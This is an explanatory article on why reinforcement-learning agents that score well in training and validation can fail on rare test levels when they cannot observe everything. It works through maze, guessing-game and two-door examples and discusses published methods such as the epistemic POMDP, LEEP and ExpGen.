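# Why reinforcement-learning agents pass validation and fail on rare test tasks under partial observability

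## What the gap is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Developers usually train several candidate agents on many versions of a task, compare them on further versions, and use the best one on new tasks. That agent can do well in both training and comparison but still fail badly on a small share of the new tasks. This risk is of particular interest when the agent cannot observe everything that affects which action is right, which researchers call partial observability.

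### An agent in a maze

Suppose an agent has to find the goal square in a maze. At each step it turns left, turns right or moves forward. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, and the episode's return is its total reward. Many researchers discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is just below 1, so that faster solutions count for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the goal after 20 steps gives a return of about 0.82, and after 100 steps about 0.37. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its actions.

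If the agent could see the whole maze, including its own position and the goal, the standard model would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information that helps predict what comes next, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there.

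In Minigrid, a standard family of grid mazes that Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) use in *No Regrets*, the agent sees only the few cells around it. Many corridors look alike from the inside, so memory matters. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case by adding to the MDP a set of observations and a rule for which observation each hidden state produces. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) therefore defines the policy on a sequence of past observations and actions.

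The ideal summary of that past is a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose the agent reaches a T-junction, and the goal lies to the left in nine out of ten mazes that fit its observations. Its belief is then 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. Going left is sensible, but in the tenth maze the agent has to notice the dead end and come back. Few practical agents compute beliefs exactly. A network with memory approximates them with a running summary that it carries from step to step.

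A level is one particular maze, whose walls, start and goal stay fixed for the whole episode. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) treats the level as a "context" that the environment draws before the episode begins. The context is part of the state, so unless the observations reveal it, the levels taken together form a POMDP.

### Two gaps

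Write $J(\pi,\ell)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$. The train-to-test gap compares the average over the training levels with the average over levels that the agent has never trained on:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{train-test}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|L_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{\ell \in L_{\text{train}}} J(\pi,\ell) \;-\; \frac{1}{|L_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{\ell \in L_{\text{test}}} J(\pi,\ell)$$

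*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) uses this form. Other papers define the gap slightly differently. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the expected return over the full distribution of levels, which a finite test set can only estimate. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, square the difference, so their measure does not show which return was higher. They also point out that a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data, so the data change whenever the policy does. This difficulty does not arise in ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification, where the data stay the same while the model changes.

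A small gap doesn't prove that an agent is good. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy will probably have a gap of zero because it is equally bad everywhere. A large gap can also be misleading. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on several games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates its levels algorithmically, using 200 levels per game. In the game heist, the agents averaged 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on new ones, a gap of 1.54. Random actions scored 3.15 on the same new levels. Because the agents showed no detectable skill on new levels, the gap of 1.54 is weak evidence of how well skill transfers.

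Scores on training levels overstate how well an agent generalizes, so careful developers hold back a validation set for choosing among policies or saved checkpoints and a test set for the final score only. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cautions that this practice does not carry over directly from supervised learning when an agent learns online, because there is no fixed dataset to divide and the object of study is the learning algorithm itself. But when a task comes in separate levels, a developer can divide the levels. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides them strictly, using only the episode returns from its validation levels for learning. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) asks researchers to state which environments they use for training and which for evaluation,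 and ideally to avoid any overlap between the two.

The validation-to-test gap belongs to the policy that won the comparison. If $\hat J_V$ and $\hat J_T$ are average scores measured on the validation and test sets, and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ are the candidates, then

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi_k}\hat J_V(\pi_k), \qquad \text{Gap}_{\text{val-test}} = \hat J_V(\hat\pi) - \hat J_T(\hat\pi).$$

The two gaps do not always occur together. An agent that scores 99% in training, 70% in validation and 70% in the test has memorised its training levels, and its developers knew that before the test. If an agent scores 99%, 95% and 80%, its developers had much less warning that its score would drop in the test.

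### Where the validation-to-test gap comes from

The cleanest way to take such a gap apart comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks and split the resulting drop in score into parts. Rewritten for returns, where higher is better, their identity reads

$$\hat J_V - \hat J_T = (\hat J_V - J_V) + (J_V - J_T) + (J_T - \hat J_T).$$

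Here $J_V$ and $J_T$, without hats, are the averages the chosen policy would get over all the levels that the validation and test procedures could produce. The last bracket is the sampling error from using a finite test set, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

Selection noise is part of the first bracket. Every measured score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, so picking the checkpoint with the highest score favours lucky checkpoints. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the margin of error on a single score at ±16.3 percentage points with 36 test items and ±4.4 with 500. Errors of this size can easily lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint.

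A shortage of rare levels also inflates the first bracket, and can do so even when there is only one candidate to evaluate. If 5% of mazes are of a rare kind, a validation set of 20 mazes will hold one on average, and quite possibly none. Running more episodes on the same 20 mazes does not help, because it gives no information about the kinds of maze missing from the set.

The middle bracket is a real difference between the two distributions. For example, the developers may have drawn the validation mazes by hand, while the test mazes come from a generator that tends to produce long corridors. Recht and colleagues point out in a footnote that a sampling procedure that systematically picks harder cases more often creates a difference in distribution, not a chance difference. So if a validation set has no rare mazes, a larger sample will fix the problem if they were missed by bad luck, but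 not if the sampling procedure leaves them out.

Testing more than one policy is necessary to tell whether a gap comes from chance, over-tuning or a difference in distribution. Recht and colleagues saw accuracy fall by 3 to 15 points on one image benchmark and by 11 to 14 on a second. Sampling error was only about one point on the larger new test set, which had 10,000 images, so they ruled out chance. To test for over-tuning, they compared many models. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, later models should have gained little on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old set came with a gain of 1.7 points on the new set for the first benchmark and 1.1 for the second. They concluded that the distribution had changed and the new images were slightly harder. The same method can be applied to agents in mazes, but the conclusion does not carry over, because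 a validation set there may hold only a few dozen levels and chance could still explain the gap.

### Rare tasks and extreme returns

People use "long tail" to describe either tasks or returns. A long-tailed task distribution has a few common kinds of task and many rare ones. Returns are long-tailed when a few extreme episodes, good or bad, largely determine the mean.

Rare tasks and rare extreme returns can each occur without the other. Suppose 60% of mazes are of one familiar type, the other 40% are split among forty types of 1% each, and the agent solves 90% of attempts on every type. The tasks have a long tail, but every return is 0 or 1, so a handful of episodes can't move the average much. Now suppose the agent runs a single maze repeatedly, with a return of 1 in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and −1,000 in the remaining one, when it falls into a pit. There are no rare tasks, but the mean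 return is −0.001 even though the typical return is 1.

The distinction matters for the remedy. More variety in the training mazes addresses the first situation and does nothing for the pit.

### Means, quantiles and the worst levels

Anyone summarising an agent's scores has to specify whether the statistics are taken over levels or over episodes. Statistics over levels use the agent's success rate on each level, while statistics over episodes use the return of each episode. If every level gets the same number of episodes, the mean is the same either way, but other statistics generally differ.

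The $\alpha$-quantile is the score that a share $\alpha$ of the cases falls at or below, and the median is the 50% quantile. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over the worst cases. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_\alpha(X)\right],$$

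where $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. They apply it over episodes of a finished policy, and also over separate training runs and over time within a run. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) likewise takes it over episodes. Rutherford and colleagues take it over levels, in a benchmark protocol that scores each agent on the levels it handles worst. At 100% CVaR is simply the mean, and as the percentage shrinks it approaches the score on the single worst level.

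A worked example shows how much the choice matters. Let 95% of mazes be common and 5% rare, with all the rare kinds lumped together. Agent A solves 98% of its attempts on common mazes and 10% on rare ones. Its mean success rate is

$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 93.1\% + 0.5\% = 93.6\%.$$

Agent A's worst 5% of levels are exactly the rare ones, so its CVaR over them is 10%. Agent B solves 93.6% of attempts on every maze, common or rare.

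| Statistic | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Median over levels | 98% | 93.6% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of levels | 10% | 93.6% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of levels | 54% | 93.6% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | 0% | 0% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | 36% | 36% |

The mean cannot separate the two agents, and the median makes A look better. CVaR over episodes cannot separate them either, because both agents fail in 6.4% of episodes, so the worst 5% are all failures for both. When every episode ends in either success or failure, the mean determines the whole distribution of episode scores, and no other statistic over episodes can add information. Only grouping the episodes by level shows that 70% of A's failures occur on 5% of the mazes. A validation set with no rare mazes would put A at about 98%, roughly four points above its true mean and 88 points above its score on the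 rare mazes.

At 10%, the formula fails for agent A if read literally. The 10% quantile is 98%, and every level scores 98% or less, so the "worst" group includes all the levels. The 54% in the table comes from the usual correction, which averages exactly the worst tenth of levels, half of them rare mazes and half common ones.

The other is that a level's measured success rate is only an estimate. If a tester ran agent B ten times on each of many mazes and averaged the 5% with the lowest measured success rates, the result would be about 75%, even though B has no weak mazes. Rutherford and colleagues guard against this by running the agent again on the levels they select.

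### What "planning collapse" means

Here, planning collapse means that an agent loses effective multi-step behaviour on some tasks but shows it on others. In the maze, the agent might walk in circles, try the same dead end again, commit to a corridor before it has enough evidence, or give up before time runs out. The term is a description, not an established technical term. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) use "policy collapse" for a policy that gets dramatically worse as training goes on. Planning collapse is different because it can occur in a policy that no longer changes.

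An agent can score low for reasons other than poor planning. Song and colleagues found an agent for the video game Sonic the Hedgehog that relied heavily on the on-screen timer and scoreboard, which happened to track progress through the training levels. It could reach the same training reward with the scoreboard as its only input. Covering the scoreboard during training raised scores on new levels by about 10%. Jeen and colleagues describe another cause of failure, in which an agent with incomplete observations misidentifies its task. In a maze, for example, it might follow a good path to the wrong door.

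*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) separates two further possibilities. Either the agent cannot represent a good enough policy, or it can but training settles on a worse one. In the one simple control problem that the paper solves exactly, training settled on a policy whose cost was 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy.

The rule an agent uses to turn its preferences into actions can greatly lower its score. In Keshari's tests on the Procgen game miner, agents that chose actions at random in proportion to their network's probabilities averaged 5.93 on new levels. The same networks averaged 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.17 of purely random play. Keshari suggests that always taking the most probable action makes the agent keep repeating a failed route, but has not isolated the cause. On a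 recording, this would look just like planning collapse, but changing the action rule would remove most of it without retraining.

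## Theory: how limited training data creates hidden information

An agent that sees a whole maze from above faces an ordinary MDP and doesn't need memory. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this changes when the agent has trained on a limited number of mazes and enters a new one. The view from above still shows the way to the goal, but the agent interprets it imperfectly, so part of the information it needs is hidden from it.

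Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favors reading, which scores 100% there, over peeking, which scores 95%. In a new zoo, reading works only as often as the robot interprets the new map correctly. If that is 80% of the time, the robot has learned the worse strategy, and this could not be seen from its scores in the training zoos. If it is 97%, reading was the right choice.

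### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues based an experiment on the same idea, using FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. From the start, they also gave it the outcome of every possible guess on every training picture, so poor exploration cannot explain the results.

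The trained DQN agent gave the same label at every step, so when its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of tries. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two other agents. One guessed at random among the ten labels after a wrong first guess. The other eliminated labels one by one, from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures.

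If the first guess is right on 90% of new pictures, an agent that repeats its error scores −20 on the other 10% and averages −2 overall. An agent that instead tries the nine remaining labels in random order makes between one and nine wrong guesses on those pictures, five on average, so it averages −0.5 overall and never scores below −9.

| After a wrong first guess | Mean | Median | Worst return | CVaR, worst 10% of episodes |
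|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same label | −2 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Guess among all ten labels | −0.88 | 0 | −20 | −8.8 |
| Try the remaining labels in random order | −0.5 | 0 | −9 | −5 |

The median return is 0 in every row because more than half of the episodes end with a correct first guess. The agents differ only in the tail of the return distribution. Guessing among all ten labels prevents most of the very low returns, but about 1.4% of episodes still end at −20.

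Training does not correct the repetition, because once the agent labels every training picture correctly, its behaviour after a mistake no longer affects its training return. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021), Ghosh's blog post about the paper, describes the same problem in a maze seen from above. The agent walks into a wall or doubles back, the next observation looks much like the last one, and the agent makes the same error again. Planning collapse can happen this way even when no walls are hidden.

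Validation pictures are also new to the agent, and one in ten triggers the failure, so a few hundred of them would expose the repeating agent. This mechanism can produce a validation-to-test gap only if the pictures that trigger the failure are rare enough for the validation set to miss them.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues formalize the argument as the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge). The model starts from a prior $P(M)$, a probability distribution over possible environments. Each environment $M$ specifies how every level works, including levels the agent has never seen. In the guessing game, an environment assigns a label to every picture. The training data $D$ rule out some environments and leave a posterior $P(M \mid D)$ over the rest. For example, many labellings of the clothes agree on the 10,000 training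 pictures but disagree on new ones.

Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then runs as follows:

1. Chance draws one environment $M$ from the posterior.
2. That environment stays in force until the episode ends.
3. The agent observes the state $s$ inside the environment, such as the picture, but never observes which $M$ it is in.

The full state is therefore the pair $(M, s)$, of which the agent sees only $s$. Proposition 5.1 of the paper links this artificial task to the real test:

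$$J_{M^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right].$$

The left side of the equation is the policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test time, given the training data. The two sides are equal because they average the same returns over the same posterior. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore also has the highest expected test return, and statisticians call such a policy Bayes-optimal.

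The best policy for a POMDP generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory generally has to choose some actions at random. Suppose the posterior gives a picture a 90% chance of being a T-shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat. An agent with memory guesses T-shirt, then coat if that fails, and averages 0.1 wrong guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without memory, given unlimited tries, should pick each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. It would then guess T-shirt 75% of the time and coat 25%, and average 0.6 wrong guesses. If it always guessed T-shirt, it would never finish when the picture is a coat.

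Proposition 5.1 holds only if the prior is well specified, meaning that the true environment really is a draw from $P(M)$. For rare tasks this is a demanding condition. One of the paper's own constructions illustrates why. An agent can "stay", which pays nothing, or "switch", which pays 1 per step in most environments but costs a large amount in a few. Let the bad environments make up 1% of the posterior and let the cost be 199. Always switching is then the optimal policy in 99% of environments, yet its average reward per step is

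$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1.$$

Choosing at random between the two actions gives an average return of −0.5, and always staying gives 0. A policy that is best almost everywhere can therefore do worse on average than choosing at random, because of a few extreme returns.

If the agent's prior is slightly off, so that its posterior puts the bad environments at 0.1% instead of 1%, always switching appears to earn about +0.8 per step. An agent that solved its epistemic POMDP perfectly would therefore switch, and would lose 1 point per step on average. Small errors in the probability of rare environments matter this much whenever the possible loss is far larger than the usual gain, and a limited training set provides little evidence about those probabilities. The equation in Proposition 5.1 is correct, but using it still requires choosing a good prior, which is the hard part.

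Adding randomness everywhere does not solve the problem either, as Ghosh and colleagues prove with a branching tree. In a tree with ten forks in a row, the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and the agent returns to the start after every miss. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first fork and then keeps to the same side, so half of its attempts succeed. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the nine later forks, about 19% succeed. If it flips a coin at every fork, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Randomness therefore helps where the agent is uncertain but hurts elsewhere. Keshari's miner agents did better when they sampled their actions, which is consistent with randomness helping under uncertainty, although nothing tied their randomness to uncertainty about the level.

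### LEEP, an approximation with four policies

Nobody can compute the posterior over environments for a game that the agent sees as images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and disagreement among them is a rough sign of uncertainty.

1. Draw four samples from the training levels, with replacement, so that the samples overlap but differ. Each sample stands in for one environment that the data allow.
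2. Train one policy on each sample, using PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected.
3. Combine the four policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. While training, penalise each policy for departing from the combined policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
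5. On new levels, act with the combined policy.

The rule for combining the policies is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose that at a junction, three of the policies give left a 90% probability and the fourth gives right a 90% probability. Averaging the policies would give left a 70% probability. LEEP gives left 50%, because a single policy that favors an action is enough to keep that action likely. If all four policies give left 90%, LEEP also gives it 90%.

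A theorem guarantees that the penalty yields the optimal memoryless policy for the four sampled environments if its weight is large enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the required weight is about 3,500, and the theorem uses the square root of the divergence. The experiments used a weight of 1 and the divergence itself, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, and the case for LEEP depends on its measured performance.

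Ghosh and colleagues tested it on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels each and five repetitions, against a PPO agent that already had a bonus for random behaviour:

- In maze, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels.
- In heist, where the agent must collect keys and open locks in the right order, it also scored clearly higher.
- In dodgeball, it again scored higher.
- In bigfish, it only matched PPO's average, though its results varied less between repetitions.

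The gap between scores on training levels and new levels was smaller for LEEP in all four games. A caption in Ghosh's blog post says LEEP generalized better in all four, which is true of the gap but not of the scores. With 50 training mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of its random initial policy. LEEP's return did not decline in this way.

Comparisons with other methods help show where LEEP's gain comes from. On maze, four policies without the penalty beat PPO but fell short of LEEP, as did a version that averaged the policies instead of taking the maximum. Distral, an older method with a similar structure designed to speed up learning on several tasks at once, learned the training levels faster but did not generalize as well as LEEP.

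These results support the theory but do not settle it. The researchers tuned the penalty's weight on maze, so heist and dodgeball are more reliable tests. They did not check whether the four policies disagreed most on the levels where PPO failed. That pattern would have linked the improvement to uncertainty more directly. The scores are averages over levels, so they do not show whether performance improved on LEEP's worst levels.

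### Training levels as fixed recordings

The epistemic POMDP concerns what an agent fails to learn about new levels. A year earlier, *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) addressed overfitting to the training levels. It treats each training level as an "instance", in which every chance event has a fixed outcome, so repeating the same sequence of actions produces exactly the same observations and rewards.

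Training on a finite set of recordings changes the task. In the real game, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In the training set, it also depends on which recording is playing, and the agent can often infer that from its history. The background may identify the recording, or its level may be the only one in training with two enemies before the first platform. The agent can then use everything it has learned about that level.

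Bertran and colleagues compare an agent that has memorized its training levels to a speed-runner, a player who knows a video game level by heart and finishes it as fast as possible. The speed-runner jumps without looking because they know the landing is safe, but the same jump is reckless on an unfamiliar level. Partial observability makes this behavior harder to prevent. The agent can use its history to identify the level, but a designer can't simply remove its memory because the agent also needs that history to estimate the hidden state.

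A slot-machine example from the paper's appendix shows the cost. Give the agent ten arms to pull, where one pays out 60% of the time and the others 30%. The right policy is always to pull the best arm, and it wins 60% of pulls. Now fix the outcomes in advance as a single training instance. At any given moment, the chance that at least one arm pays out is

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.7^9 \approx 98\%.$$

An agent that has memorised the recording can therefore switch between arms and win about 98% of its pulls in training. If it chooses at random among the arms that win at each pull in the recording, the same sequence wins only about 36% of pulls on a new instance. Training reinforces the memorised sequence because it earns more reward on the recording.

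For a policy fixed in advance, the average return over a random set of training levels is an unbiased estimate of its true value, as Bertran and colleagues prove. Training undoes this by choosing the policy after the levels are known, much as picking the best checkpoint favours lucky ones. Their bound on the resulting gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left|V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|} \times \text{MI}(I, \pi)},$$

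where $V^I_\pi$ is the policy's value on the training set $I$, $V_\pi$ its value over all levels, $|I|$ the number of training levels, and $C$ the width of the range of possible values, centred on zero. $\text{MI}(I,\pi)$ is the mutual information between the training levels and the learned policy, including its memory. It measures how much someone could learn about which levels were in the training set by inspecting the policy. The bound therefore shrinks in two ways, with more levels or with a policy that carries less information about them.

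In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent earns 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise, so the range of values is 10. With 500 training levels, the bound guarantees an average gap of at most 1 point only if the mutual information is below 2.5 nats, or about 3.6 bits. That is very little for a neural network to retain from 500 levels. Bertran and colleagues did not measure the mutual information in their experiments, so the bound shows what to reduce but cannot be used to predict the size of the gap. The bound also applies to average returns, and an average gap of half a point could come from complete failure on 5% of levels.

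In their experiment, several agents were trained on 500 CoinRun levels and one on an unlimited supply. The ensemble in the table divides the training levels into ten groups and has a separate policy for each, but only the average of these policies plays the game. A shortcut that works for only one group therefore rarely earns reward.

| Agent | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
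| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| With a penalty on large network weights | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| With the penalty and randomly masked images | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The baseline did best in training and worst on new levels, where it missed the coin about a quarter of the time. The agent trained on unlimited levels missed it about a tenth of the time. On the training levels, that agent took 4.65 more steps on average than the baseline when it reached the coin. Bertran and colleagues read this as evidence that the baseline speed-runs. The difference fits that reading, but the standard deviation across levels was 8.39 steps, so it is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the difference in returns.

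### Would more levels or better representations be enough?

In principle, training on more levels solves the problem that both accounts describe. As the number of levels grows, memorising details stops helping and the training set becomes more like the real game. The CoinRun agent trained on unlimited levels lost only 0.09 points on new ones. In Ghosh's terms, the posterior narrows until the remaining environments are nearly alike. In the zookeeper example, the agent eventually reads maps well enough that it no longer needs to peek.

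The number of training levels an agent needs in practice has to be found by experiment. A long tail of rare levels makes that number much harder to reach, because adding levels covers the common cases first. If one maze in a thousand is of a certain kind, a training set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, while a set of 10,000 contains about ten. An agent can therefore have ample data on average and still be in the position of the poorly trained zookeeper when it meets one of those mazes.

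The other candidate is a better representation. A network that ignored irrelevant details such as colours and backgrounds might read new levels correctly and have little uncertainty left to manage. Ghosh and colleagues maintain that no choice of representation can fully solve the problem. That claim is too strong if it includes a perfect representation, since an agent that could read any map without error would need nothing else. It is more persuasive if it covers only the representations that agents learn from limited data.

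Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* by hiding the walls and the goal from an agent with memory, so that no visual detail could identify the maze. The agent reached the goal in 85% of its 128 training mazes but did about as well as random movement in new ones. It probably bumped into walls until it recognised the maze and then followed a memorised route, as they had predicted. This agrees with Bertran's account, because the history alone was enough to identify the level. Hiding the walls also removed the information an agent would need to read the maze's layout, so better representations could still help when the walls are visible.

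How much a policy gains from ignoring irrelevant detail seems to differ from game to game. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a policy that ignores the characters' colours will probably generalize well in bigfish, which may be why LEEP gained nothing there. In maze and heist, a correct solution has to depend on the particular layout, and methods based on ignoring such detail had brought little improvement.

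ExpGen keeps LEEP's ensemble but replaces its random actions with purposeful exploration. It adds a policy trained only to visit as many different places as possible. The agent takes the ensemble's action when the members agree, and otherwise uses the exploring policy to move somewhere new. With 200 training levels, the exploring policy's score dropped by 1.7% on new mazes, while the score of a policy trained to reach the goal dropped by 38.8%. ExpGen solved 74% of new heist levels and 83% of new mazes, where the previous best was 66%. Combining ExpGen with a method that ignores irrelevant detail gave the best results across the whole Procgen suite, which suggests that better representations and better handling of uncertainty each help.

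When Zisselman and colleagues added only memory to the agents trained for reward, performance got worse. Under the theory, an agent needs memory to recover from its errors, but an agent that rarely errs in training benefits more from using it to recognise levels.

Later work controls the information about training tasks directly. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate human players, some of whom could see only their character's immediate surroundings. The agents had the full view in either case. Players with the restricted view had to search, and agents that copied them did better on new maze and heist levels than agents that copied fully informed players. The paper's bound contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the information about the task that reaches the demonstrator's decisions and $m$ is the number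 of tasks demonstrated. This is close in form to Bertran's bound, but it applies to imitation, where the agent copies recorded actions instead of learning from reward. Restricting the view can also hurt the agent if the player can no longer perform the task well, and the bound includes a separate term for that.

Not all theorists accept that the agent has to adapt during the episode. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a single policy that depends only on the current state and performs well on average across environments. It contrasts this with the POMDP approach, in which the agent infers its environment from history. It also cites a 2023 result by Ye and colleagues that, for some families of tasks, no method can find the optimal policy for each individual task without further experience of it. A fixed policy is simpler to analyse, but in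 the guessing game it cannot eliminate guesses that have already failed.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) treats unobserved features of the environment, such as friction or the position of doors, as the hidden part of a POMDP, and infers a belief about them from a short record of movement in the new environment. An exploratory policy collects that record without earning any reward. An agent that gets only one attempt at a rare maze starts without such a record, so it has to use part of the attempt to find out where it is.

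## Theory: why plans fail in rare hidden situations

Finding out which maze it is in takes an agent time and can make it lose reward, so the agent needs a way to decide how much the information is worth. The theory of planning over beliefs gives the ideal answer for an agent with a correct model of the task, including how common each kind of level is. This assumption excludes the problem of limited training data, which creates the epistemic POMDP. Even with a correct model, plans can fail on rare levels for at least four reasons.

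### Planning over beliefs

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use a corridor of four squares to illustrate how an agent updates its beliefs about where it is. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, and a wall at each end keeps it in the corridor. At first the agent is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares become 10%, 45% and 45%. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 10%, 16% and 74%. Each time, not seeing the goal is evidence that the agent was not on square 2, because from there it would probably have reached the goal.

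The rule behind these numbers is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

Here $b$ is the old belief, $a$ the action and $o$ the new observation. The sum is the predicted probability of each possible new state after the action. The factor $O$ is the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the new belief add up to 1.

If the hidden fact stays fixed during the episode, as the layout of a maze does, a possibility whose probability starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. An agent that estimated its starting belief by counting 30 training mazes, none of them rare, could never conclude that it was in a rare one.

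The belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps it choose, so the agent can plan as if the belief were the state of an ordinary MDP. The value of a belief is

$$V(b) = \max_a\left[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V(b'_{a,o})\right],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $b'_{a,o}$ the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. Information has no separate term. It raises the value of an action only because the agent can choose better afterwards.

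Kaelbling and colleagues demonstrate this with the tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the correct door gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. When the agent has no information about where the tiger is, opening either door has an expected reward of −45. After hearing one growl, the agent is 85% sure of the tiger's side, but opening the other door still has an expected reward of −6.5. After two growls from the same side, it is 97% sure, and the expected reward rises to 6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

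Computing such policies exactly is rarely practical. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 27 two-step conditional plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Good algorithms discard most of these plans early, but larger tasks still require approximations.

### A two-door example

Suppose the prize is behind the left door in 98% of levels and behind the right door in the other 2%. The door with the prize pays +10 and the other one −100. The agent can inspect the doors first, which costs 1 and reveals the answer. Always opening the left door averages

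$$0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 100 = 7.8.$$

Inspecting first always gives $10 - 1 = 9$. A planner with the correct belief therefore inspects.

Suppose a developer has trained one agent of each kind and compares them on 30 validation levels. The probability that none of the 30 has its prize on the right is $0.98^{30}$, or 54.5%. In that case, the agent that always goes left scores 10, the agent that inspects scores 9, and the developer selects the worse policy.

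| Policy | True mean | Worst 2% of levels | Validation score with no rare level | Validation score with one rare level in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the left door | 7.8 | −100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Inspect, then open | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The selected policy then has an expected validation-to-test gap of 2.2 points, all from levels the validation set missed by chance. Including a single rare level in the validation set would have reversed the choice.

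### When a high average justifies neglecting the tail

In the value equation, each hidden state counts in proportion to its probability. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of levels with the prize on the right. Always opening the left door then averages

$$10(1-\varepsilon) - 100\varepsilon = 10 - 110\varepsilon,$$

and inspecting averages 9. Inspection raises the mean only if $10 - 110\varepsilon < 9$, which means $\varepsilon > 1/110$, or about 0.91%.

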